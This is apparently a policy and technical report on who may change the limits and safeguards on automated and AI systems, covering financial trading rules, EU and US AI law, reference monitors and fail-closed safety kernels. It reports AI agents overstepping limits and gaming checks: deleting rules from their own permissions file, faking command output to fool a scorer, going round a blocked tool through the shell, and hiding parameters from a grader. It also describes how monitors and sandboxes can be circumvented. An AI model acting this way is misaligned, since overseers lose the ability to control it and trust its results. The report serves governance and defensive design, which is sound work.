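Some firms have given up control of their limits to trading venues rather than to customers. FINRA, the US securities industry's own regulator, publishes the problems its inspections find. Its *Market Access Rule* (2024) reports that some firms let an alternative trading system set the financial thresholds for their bond orders without involving the firm. In the 2026 edition, the finding also covers exchanges and is no longer limited to bonds. This suggests that the practice is wider than FINRA first described, though FINRA does not give the number of firms.

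When a trading venue sets the threshold, an established outside organisation controls it, and the trading program cannot change it. But the venue does not bear the firm's losses and may not know what the firm is doing elsewhere. Suppose a firm can afford an exposure of $10 million and trades on two venues, each of which sets a threshold of $10 million. The firm can then build up $20 million of exposure even though both controls work. A firm that sets its own thresholds can divide the $10 million between the venues, for example $6 million and $4 million, a method the SEC accepts. The party outside the program that controls the settings therefore has to be the one that knows the firm's total exposure and is responsible for it.

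FINRA also found firms without adequate procedures for changing their thresholds during the day. Some did not require prior approval, some did not record the reason for a change, and some did not make sure that temporary increases were reversed. Even if an authorized person had a good reason to raise a limit, a firm that does not reverse the increase keeps trading under a limit it approved only for an afternoon.

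### Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas, the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, had a limit that nobody changed. It was a broker-dealer that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated order router responded to 212 small customer orders by sending millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), these led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million.

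The fault came from code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The code split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it could stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test the old code again. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused the old code's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the installation. When orders with the switch turned on reached that server, the old code sent out orders and, without its counter, did not stop. Staff trying to fix the problem then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which started the old code there too.

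The unwanted trades collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but the positions reached about $6.65 billion. The limit had no effect because Knight had not linked the account to any automated control on the firm's overall exposure. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened and did not display the limits, so the people watching it had to know them already. The tool also produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

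The SEC found that Knight lacked some controls, had others that could not block an order, described its controls inadequately in writing and reviewed them poorly. Knight's first review under the rule had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and it did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC did not accuse Knight of giving up exclusive control of its settings, and no customer, outsider or program had changed the $2 million figure. But protecting a setting from change is of little use if the setting is not connected to the point where orders leave the firm. Knight agreed, without admitting or denying the findings, to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013), which was less than 3% of what the error had cost the firm.

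### How the two rules differ

| | Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Market Access Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds authority | The manufacturer, by implication | The broker-dealer with market access |
| What is protected | Settings and rules that affect people's health and safety | Credit and capital thresholds, and checks for mistaken or unlawful orders |
| Which changes are barred | Changes by the machine or its operators that could lead to a hazardous situation | Any change by a customer, affiliate or venue, except to regulatory checks handed over by contract |
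| What proof is required | Evidence of interventions, collected by the machine; a five-year log; one year of decision data for machines that develop their own behaviour | Recorded reasons for the thresholds and for changing them; a yearly review; a yearly certificate from the chief executive |

Who controls a setting depends on how quickly the right value changes. A machine's safe speed near a person changes little over the years, so the manufacturer can set it before the sale. A customer's finances can deteriorate in a morning, so only a firm that is monitoring them can adjust the setting in time. Spending caps for AI agents are closer to the second case. If only the company that built the purchasing agent could change the €500 cap, the finance director would have to ask that company to raise it whenever printer cartridges became more expensive.

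The Machinery Regulation is stronger than the Market Access Rule on changes made by the system itself, however, because it expressly covers them. The Market Access Rule keeps customers, affiliates and venues from controlling the settings, but the broker-dealer's own trading software is part of the firm. If the firm's AI trading agent raised the firm's capital threshold, no outsider would have changed anything. The change would probably still breach other parts of the rule, which restrict access to authorised persons and require supervisory procedures. But a firm that had formally authorised its agent to adjust thresholds could argue that it had kept exclusive control. A manufacturer could not make that argument about a hazardous change under the Machinery Regulation, because the design has to prevent the machine from making it. A company that wanted to protect its spending caps would do well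 to combine the two approaches by giving its finance director authority over the caps and expressly banning the agent from changing them.

A log can establish that someone changed a setting, but not whether the setting was good. The chief executive's certificate is meant to cover that, but it is only as reliable as the chief executive's knowledge. Knight's chief executive signed one in March 2012, five months before the loss. By mistake, it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Better drafting would hardly have helped, because the chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements all believed that the firm was complying.

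A record of the software running on each server, like the one Annex III will require of machines, might have helped Knight more, because it would have shown that one of the eight servers differed from the rest. Someone would still have had to read it, though, and nobody acted on the 97 emails about the fault that Knight's systems generated before the market opened that morning.

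## How AI laws, codes and draft standards word the requirement

Recital 73 of the EU's AI Act contains a sentence much like the Machinery Regulation's ban on hazardous changes made by the machinery itself, but a recital is one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. Under the recital, oversight measures for a high-risk AI system should guarantee, "where appropriate", that it is subject to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The system should also respond to its human operator, and the people who oversee it should have the competence, training and authority to do so.

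The information page *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals are not binding on their own, but that authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. A regulator therefore cannot act against the maker of a system that raised its own limit for breaching recital 73 alone. The regulator must find an article that the maker breached, and can use the recital only to argue for reading that article broadly.

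The wording would leave gaps even if it were binding. "Where appropriate" lets the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, argue that a given system needs no such constraint. "In-built" suggests a constraint inside the product, so it may not cover a spending cap that the deployer, the organisation using the system, keeps in its own payment software. "Overridden" could mean only that the system acts against a constraint that is still in place. On that reading, a system that raises its limit from €500 to €5,000 and then obeys the new limit has changed the constraint but not overridden it. A court would probably reject such a literal reading because it would make the guarantee ineffective. The Machinery Regulation avoids this problem by referring to modifications of settings.

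### Articles 9, 14 and 15

The purchasing agent is a poor test of these articles because buying office supplies is not a high-risk use under the Act. Suppose instead that an AI system keeps the pressure in a town's gas network within safe limits. It is high-risk because it is a safety component of the gas supply. An EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus narrowed that category in July 2026 by excluding systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. The provider has built in a pressure ceiling of 4 bar. The system keeps learning in use, and when gas runs short on cold mornings, it raises the ceiling to 5 bar to meet demand.

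The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it must, where appropriate, add "adequate mitigation and control measures", and the remaining risk must be acceptable. If the provider could have foreseen that the system would raise its own limit, it had to manage that risk like any other. Foreseeability is easier to prove than before 2026 because the OpenAI incident showed publicly how far agents may go to get past an obstacle.

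However, Article 9 lets the provider choose the measure. The provider could make it impossible for the system to change the ceiling, or it could install an alarm that alerts an engineer whenever the ceiling moves and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Only the first option meets the principle that a system cannot alter its own controls. Article 9 also does not specify who may change the ceiling once the network operator is using the system. It requires regular review and updating, so the provider needs some way to revise its measures, but that could be a new software version or a setting that the operator adjusts.

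Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers people's power over the system. The provider must enable the people overseeing the system to stop it, detect anomalies, and disregard, override or reverse its output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. If a system sets a pressure too high, for example, an engineer must be able to lower it. The European Commission's current text has no equivalent wording on the system's power over its own constraints.

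The best argument that Article 14 contains such a ban rests on its first paragraph, which requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Engineers who believe the ceiling is 4 bar when it is 5 are not overseeing the system effectively, and recital 73 supports this reading. Oversight measures must also be commensurate with the system's autonomy, so a system that learns and acts by itself needs stronger ones. The provider could answer that the control room displays the new ceiling and that an engineer can reset it at any time. On that view, the system may change the ceiling as long as the change is visible and reversible. This answer is reasonable if the engineer has an hour to react, but weak if the higher pressure can damage a pipe within minutes.

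*Article 15* of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the European Commission's text, the cybersecurity paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. This wording covers a hacker who raises the pressure ceiling, but not a system that raises its own ceiling, because the system isn't a third party. It is unclear whether the wording covers an employee of the network operator who raises the ceiling without permission.

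The robustness paragraph of Article 15 applies even when no outsider is involved. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within them or in their surroundings. The raised ceiling is an error when judged against what the provider intended, but an improvement when judged by how reliably the town gets its gas. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that both robustness and cybersecurity demand resilience against disruptions to performance. On that reading, Article 15 is a poor fit for a system that removes a limit to perform better.

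The same paragraph has a rule on feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale, where possibly biased outputs become inputs for later operations. This rule would help if the gas system were learning from its own mistaken forecasts of demand, but it does not address a change to the ceiling as such. Article 43(4) separately covers which changes to a learning system require a new assessment.

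Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets certain conditions in that law. The robustness requirements still apply.

A provider would probably breach Article 9 if it ignored a foreseeable change of this kind, but it would have a reasonable defence under all three articles if it anticipated the change and chose to detect it rather than prevent it.

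### Postponed dates

None of these three articles applies yet. The general starting date for the high-risk rules was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include gas supply. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. AI in machinery now falls under the Machinery Regulation. According to the amendment's recitals, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

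Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. The rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the starting date, and recital 39 of the amendment extends this exemption to a whole model line. If the provider lawfully sells one gas controller in November 2027, it can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting Articles 9, 14 and 15. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

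The exemption gives providers a reason not to change old designs. A provider that later wants to put the pressure ceiling where the system cannot change it may have to change the design significantly, and would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements at once.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which companies can build into many different products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can use the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", though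 developers may rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

In the code's safety chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs state that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. For those companies, the chapter describes the danger of a model undermining its own controls in more detail than the Act does.

Signatories must examine four specified risks for every such model. One is loss of control, meaning that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An appendix lists capabilities that may create systemic risks, including the capability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment". The code does not define "implementation environment", but a file with an agent's permissions would naturally be part of it. Bosch's coding agent deleted two rules from such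 a file, so at least a simple form of this capability exists in an ordinary commercial product. A developer must take the capability into account when identifying risks, but is not in breach merely because its model has it.

Under Measure 4.1, signatories decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and must add a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility of mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Suppose a filter stops 99 out of 100 dangerous requests, letting 1% through. If the filter is off for 2% of the time, and dangerous requests arrive evenly, almost 3% get through. A developer that found 1% acceptable and left no margin would have underestimated the risk by a factor of almost three. The code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but does not set its size.

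This is a sensible way to handle doubtful controls, but it differs from keeping them out of the model's reach. A developer may accept that a model could switch off its filter, estimate how often that would happen, and proceed if the total risk stays below its threshold. Such an estimate needs evidence, and an appendix requires signatories to test their mitigations and consider how far anyone or anything has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them so far. But developers can only record failures they notice, so a filter that a model disabled without leaving a trace would count as having worked.

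Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safety mitigations and gives examples, such as filtering a model's outputs or training it to refuse some requests. The last example, "other emerging safety mitigations", includes defences against a model's ability to subvert its other mitigations. The list is only illustrative, so a signatory may choose different measures, but its mitigations must be robust under adversarial pressure. The code's examples of such pressure are attempts by users to talk a model out of its rules and attempts to retrain it, both of which normally come from people. The requirement could also be read to cover pressure from the model itself, because signatories are to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risks, and a filter that withstands users but not the model reduces those risks less.

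The security rules go further by counting AI models as possible insider threats. Signatories must define whom they are protecting their models against, including insiders. The glossary's definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks. The prescribed measures include background checks for staff, sandboxes around models, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

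These rules mainly protect the model's weights from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, not settings such as a spending cap or a monitor's alert threshold. They mention sabotage by models, which could include disabling a monitor, but the specific measure listed against it is the check of training data. It is also doubtful whether they cover an agent that deletes a rule only to finish its work, because they use the word "hostile". They do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

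Sandboxes are useful, but OpenAI's agents each had one and still found one another through a shared package service. A signatory in the same position could have installed the sandboxing the code lists and still failed to achieve its objective.

### Standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into something an engineer can check. Compliance with a European standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has listed a standard for the AI Act, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission has not yet listed prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management. CEN-CENELEC completed the draft in May 2026 and sent it to the national standards bodies for comment, with a warning that it may change without notice. The German consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026. That leaves about a year to revise and adopt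 the standard before the first high-risk duties apply.

The public part contains the scope, the table of contents and some of the definitions, while the requirements are in the paid text. Clause 9, "Risk control", has subheadings on the order in which to choose measures, their implementation and verification, the remaining risk, and whether the set of measures is complete. Providers are to monitor the effectiveness of their controls throughout the system's life, including after sale. This would at least give the provider of the gas system a chance to notice that the ceiling had moved.

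Under the standard's scope, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard will not specify what level is acceptable. If the final version keeps this approach, two providers could follow the same process and reach different conclusions about whether an alarm on the pressure ceiling is enough.

The draft also repeats the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. This fits cases like the one in the OpenAI incident, where one agent took another's "GO" as permission to attack. The provider would have to consider whether another company's AI system could persuade the gas controller to raise its ceiling. For human oversight, the draft refers to a companion, prEN 18229-1, so any detailed rule based on recital 73 may well belong there.

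According to its abstract, the ISO/IEC specification on controllability, TS 8200, covers subjects including the process and cost of transferring control and how to react to uncertainty during a transfer. Controllability in this sense requires a party outside the system that can take control of it. But the person who takes control may not be the one entitled to set the system's limits. For example, an engineer who takes manual control of the gas network at night can lower the pressure but may have no right to change the next day's ceiling. The specification applies to organisations of every type, but it has been available only since April 2024 and is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

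### Reporting duties in California and New York

California and New York regulate the developers of frontier models, which both states define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring", even if no harm results.

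The fourth kind applies only if the model uses deception outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on the model, or its use, will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the things the law lists, such as evading the control of its developer or user.

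An agent that openly deletes a rule, as Bosch's did, is therefore outside the definition, however important the rule. A model that secretly raises a €500 spending cap is also outside it, because the possible damage is far too small. These limits make sense because a state office could not read a report about every altered settings file, and developers need to be able to provoke deception in tests without reporting each success. But requiring deception excludes a model that openly disables an important safeguard when nobody is checking the log.

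It is unclear whether the OpenAI incident of July 2026 would meet the definition. OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to make agents tamper with their own grading, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. The agents faked command output, but apparently to fool the automated scorer, not people. SB 53 does not specify whether deceiving a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer. Someone would also have to show that the agents' conduct increased the risk of catastrophic harm.

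SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, even before any incident. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by "internal or external parties", and how they manage risks from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" when they use their models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

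The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. A developer could put its monitors on a separate system, or it could publish and follow a weaker measure, such as reviewing the monitors' settings every month. It may also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then see the change but cannot veto it.

New York first took a different approach. Its governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review reported that safety incidents under the original version included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, among them "controls limiting ability to modify a frontier model". This category did not mention deception by the model,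 so a technician's mistake could have fallen under it as easily as a model's interference.

The New York State Legislature's amendment to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed that text and adopted California's definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the clause on deceptive subversion as part of the amended law. Developers benefit from having one definition in both states, but New York lost the only wording in either law that directly addressed a failed control, regardless of who or what caused the failure.

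New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California, which gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York gives them 72 hours, and the period can start before they are certain, once they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. If both laws had been in effect and had covered the intrusion, OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July at the latest in New York and by 4 August in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

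A reporting deadline does not help if the model's deception succeeds, because the developer does not know there is anything to report. The duty to report therefore depends on monitoring that the model has not subverted, which neither New York's law nor California's explicitly requires. New York requires the published framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the risk of circumvention, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. In New York, a large developer that does not follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

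### Who may change a control

| Text | Legal force | What is protected | Who may change it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 73 | Aid to interpretation | Built-in constraints on high-risk systems | No one named; the system must not override them | Prevent |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Health, safety and fundamental rights | No one named; the provider chooses the measures | Assess and reduce risk |
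| AI Act, Article 14 | As for Article 9 | People's ability to oversee and stop the system | No one named; provider and deployer put measures in place | Enable oversight |
| AI Act, Article 15 | As for Article 9 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No one named; excludes "unauthorised third parties" | Prevent disruption |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Safety mitigations and model weights | No one named for settings; the developer assigns responsibility | Assess, mitigate and report |
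| prEN 18228 | Draft | Health, safety and fundamental rights | No one named in the public part | Assess and control risk |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary | Ability to control a system | No one named in the public part | Guidance on design and testing |
| California SB 53 | Binding | The public, from catastrophic risk | No one named; the developer writes the framework | Publish, assess and report |
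| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | The public, from catastrophic risk | No one named; the developer writes the framework | Publish, assess and report |

The Code of Practice comes closest to naming an authority. Signatories must assign responsibility for managing systemic risks, including the measures against them, at every level of the company. They must also assure the board or another suitable independent body that those measures are adequate. If a company did this well, an employee who wanted to switch off a monitor would know whom to ask. But the code does not reserve the decision to that person, whereas the Market Access Rule reserves trading limits to the broker-dealer. The code requires signatories to log updates to the safety framework with the date, the reason and a version number, but it has no equivalent rule for a change to a single filter or threshold.

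The AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer but does not specify who decides on a particular setting. Recital 73 gives the overseers authority to carry out their role, which Article 14 describes as monitoring, intervening and stopping. That authority probably does not include a right to raise the gas network's pressure ceiling. If the provider's contract with the network operator does not cover this, both companies could claim that right, or each could assume that the other was checking the value.

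The two state laws refer to the danger that a model will subvert its controls or circumvent oversight, but they leave authority over the controls to the developer. The word "unauthorized" in their rules on protecting weights implies that someone can authorise a change, but does not specify who. Neither law requires a person to hold that authority. A developer could publish a framework in which one AI model sets the alert thresholds for monitoring another, and that arrangement alone would not breach either law.

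## Placing controls where the system cannot reach them

Most AI laws and codes let a company decide where a control runs, and that decision largely determines whether the system can change it. The purchasing agent's €500 limit could be a sentence in the prompt (the text the model reads before it acts), a line in a settings file, or a check inside the same running program as the agent. In all three places, the agent can decline to follow the limit.

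### Requests the system can decline

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compare coding agents with operating systems, whose designers have spent five decades learning to contain untrusted programs. The paper gives three reasons not to rely on a rule in the prompt. The model may not follow it. Other text in the same input, such as a supplier's price list, may override it. Nobody can inspect a neural network closely enough to show that it will always obey the rule.

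Putting controls in a settings file does not protect them if the agent can write to it. Li and colleagues ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI) in isolated containers with the same underlying model. In the most permissive mode, each agent wrote to its own settings file in all five runs. The researchers did not test whether the agents then applied the new settings, though Claude Code did so in Bosch's case.

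The third option, a check inside the agent's own program, has two weaknesses. A Python program can replace its own functions while it runs, so an agent that can run code inside the program can swap the function that compares an order with €500 for one that always returns "yes". Even an intact check covers only the tool that contains it. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but the agent could write the same file with a shell command. The agent did so in all five runs with a real model, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The agent may not have been trying to evade the check, since the shell was another way to finish the task.

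### The reference monitor

The standard test for whether a program can get around a control comes from Anderson's (1972) *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. Anderson was concerned with a legitimate user who writes a program that switches off the security checks. An AI agent working with company credentials is in much the same position as that user.

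Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a list of what "an external authority" has authorised. The mechanism must meet three conditions:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It is always invoked, so no access takes place without a check.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

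A spending limit fails the first condition if the agent can edit it, and the second if the agent knows a company credit card number that lets it bypass the limit. The third condition is needed because the first two are of little use if nobody can confirm that they hold. Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell operating system of the time. The system suspended its memory checks while working on a user's behalf, and with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse.

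NIST's catalogue of security controls still contains the three conditions, almost word for word. But CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows that the reference monitor is in none of the catalogue's baselines, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An organisation can therefore adopt even the strictest baseline without having a reference monitor.

Some products use a second AI model to judge what the agent is about to do. Such a monitor fails the third condition, because nobody can analyse a large model completely. It may also fail the first. Li and colleagues found that the monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI both read text the agent has written, and that Codex CLI stores its monitor's verdict in a file the agent can change. They did not try to trick either monitor into approving something harmful, so their results don't show how easy that would be.

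### One order, step by step

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to buy a printer for €640 and has already spent €900 that day. In a design that meets Anderson's conditions, the order passes through five steps.

1. **Request.** The agent sends the supplier's name, the product, the price and the delivery address to the company's payment service. It has no card number or bank login, so it can't do more than ask.
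2. **Enforcement point.** The payment service runs on another computer under another account. The agent can send it requests but can't change its code or settings. The service first establishes which agent is asking, since a reference monitor is useless if one program can pass itself off as another.
3. **Policy check.** The service adds €640 to the €900 in its own records. The total of €1,540 is within the daily cap, but the order is over the €500 limit, so it goes to the finance director, who approves it.
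4. **Signed decision.** The service issues a short message that permits one payment of €640 to this supplier, for this order number, within ten minutes. It signs the message with a secret key that the agent does not have.
5. **Execution.** The component that makes payments checks the signature, pays, and marks the order number as used.

The signature matters because the decision and the payment may happen on different machines. If the agent changes €640 to €6,400 on the way, the signature no longer matches. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes the same kind of permission for financial agents, temporary and valid only for the exact action that was checked. A general permission to "buy a printer" would let the agent choose a more expensive one after approval.

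The sequence works only if the agent has no other way to pay. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a similar design for cloud systems, addresses this by making the target systems reject every credential except the broker's own. In the company's case, the bank would accept payments only from the payment service. Otherwise, the agent could skip steps 2 to 4 by using an old company card saved in a supplier's web shop.

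Agents also often do several things at once, and an approval step may not stop all of them. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks that companies use to build agents. Five can pause an action until a person approves it, but in all five, other actions the agent had started at the same time went ahead. If the agent orders the printer and a €480 set of matching toner together, the toner order can go out while the finance director is still considering the printer. If the director then rejects the printer, the company will still have bought the toner.

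With live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not happen in more realistic customer-service tasks, where the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw may be rare in everyday use. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds every action until the person decides. The gate added about a millisecond per change and blocked no legitimate changes in the customer-service tasks.

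### When the control does not answer

Suppose the payment service crashes when the agent needs to order €120 worth of paper. If the software skips the check and lets the order through, the design is fail-open, and anyone who can crash the service can remove the spending limits. A fail-closed design refuses the order until the service is back. It also refuses when the reply is garbled or the signature is wrong, because an agent or an attacker may be able to cause those faults too.

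Some commercial products already block actions when their monitor fails. Li and colleagues tested the model-based monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failure, including an empty reply, a dropped connection and 100 seconds without a response. Both monitors blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. A control that was never there, perhaps because someone forgot to install it, is harder to handle. Nothing sends a request that could fail, so the agent itself has to refuse to start without the control.

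### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, published in June 2026, Dobrin and Chmiel describe software that combines these ideas. Their company, ARYA Labs, uses it to govern an AI system that modifies its own components. The "kernel" is a program that authorises or refuses each consequential action. It must run as a separate process, sit on the only path to the action, fail closed, and leave signed evidence of what it allowed.

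Before a request reaches the kernel, it passes four checkpoints, from the web server down to the individual tool call, and each can refuse it independently. If a developer leaves one out, the software doesn't build. The agent won't start unless it can reach the kernel, and it stops taking consequential actions if the kernel is unreachable for longer than a set time, even if the agent itself disabled the kernel.

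Dobrin and Chmiel contrast this with products such as Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose checks run inside the agent's own process and cover only the calls a developer has connected to them. ARYA Labs has a stake in that comparison, but Li and colleagues found the same weakness in Gemini CLI's file tool.

In the main test, the developers ran a copy of their production system against an adversary designed to escape. Out of 1,000 attempted self-modifications, 704 targeted the protected core, which includes the policy and the kernel itself. The kernel refused all 704 and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. The 296 approvals matter because a kernel that refused everything would also have stopped all 704 attacks. After the developers used the operator's kill switch, the kernel refused all 300 further attempts, including 91 harmless ones.

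In a separate series of 6,240 authorisation requests, the adversary forged permissions, reused old ones and tried to raise its own level of autonomy. No request that should have failed got through. The compiled kernel handled 6,038 of them, and the rest went to the decision logic on its own.

These results are less conclusive than they look. The same company built the kernel, the system it governs and the adversary, so the tests cover attacks that its developers had thought of. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the count excludes other kinds of attack and that no outside team has yet tried to break a live installation. The 704 refusals are also not 704 independent tests, because a fixed rule that blocks one attempt on the core will block the next attempt of the same kind. The variety of attacks is more informative than the count, and Dobrin and Chmiel list eight classes. Anderson made the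 general point in 1972 that a system's security is still unknown after hired attackers fail to break in.

The tests also made the substantial assumption that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the environment of the program that holds the policy. In all three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, one process could read secrets from another's environment if both ran under the same user account. A company therefore gains little separation by running its payment service in a separate process if that process still runs under the agent's account.

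### What the proof covers

Dobrin and Chmiel also report a machine-checked proof that the kernel fails closed. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible input. However, they proved only a small part of the running code.

The proof covers the decision function of a circuit breaker, a component that stops sending requests to a service that keeps failing. After a waiting period, the breaker lets one trial request through and resumes normal operation if that request succeeds. The function takes three inputs: the breaker's state (normal, stopped or trial), whether the waiting period is over, and whether a trial request is already under way. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible cases. The proof shows that the function permits a request only in the normal state, in the stopped state once the waiting period is over, or in the trial state when no other trial is running.

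Twelve cases are few enough to check by hand, and the developers also have an ordinary test that covers all of them. The proof doesn't establish that the two inputs are correct. It also doesn't cover the code that verifies signatures, evaluates the policy or keeps the log, which the developers have only tested. The proof is about the breaker, which is part of the client software that calls the kernel, so it doesn't cover the kernel's own decision to allow an action. A second proof covers how the checkpoints combine, but it applies to a mathematical model of them and not to the code.

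Even so, outage handling is a sensible place to start, because errors in it are easy to make and hard to notice. The work also shows how hard Anderson's third condition is to meet, since a team that set out to meet it more than fifty years later has proved only twelve cases of its running code.

### A self-improving agent and its grader

The Darwin Gödel Machine could remove the markers that its grader relied on because they were in code it was allowed to rewrite. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a self-improving research agent that avoids this problem. The agent may edit its prompts, tools, memory and procedures, which make up its genome. A fixed kernel holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget and the rules for accepting changes. Under this design, anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel.

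The agents work in sandboxes that do not contain the kernel's code or the hidden data. When the system proposes a change to its genome, the kernel first rejects any edit that alters a kernel file by even one byte. It then compares the new version with the old one on two sets of tasks. The new version must not do noticeably worse on either set and may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run. An unusually large improvement is held for human review because it may be a sign of cheating.

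The separation appears to have held. Ganesan saw no agent try to read hidden data or leave its sandbox, but did not search the transcripts systematically for such attempts. The experiments made little use of the safeguard against self-modification. The kernel graded only one proposed change and rejected it for costing twice as much as the existing version.

The agents still exploited the scoring four times without changing it. One task was to build the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers, with size measured by the scorer's count of parameters. An agent moved four parameters into ordinary program code, where the scorer did not count them, and reported a network with one parameter instead of five. In an astronomy task, an agent noticed that the scorer set no limit on credit for certain weak signals and submitted 279 of them. Ganesan reports that two of the verifiers stayed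 exploitable for a full round of the search before they were fixed.

Hidden test data helps against this, but only for tasks that have it. For problems with an exact answer, the kernel reruns the same verifier where the agent cannot reach it, so the agent can still exploit any loophole in the verifier.

In the most striking failure, an agent that sets up tasks for other agents got a scoring scale backwards, and the kernel then kept the agents doing the search from changing it. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The scale gave 1.0 to a solution with 186 comparisons and 0.455 to the record, and it would have given 0.364 to a new record of 179. An automatic validation, an adversarial audit and an independent check all missed the error. It did no harm only because no agent found a better solution.

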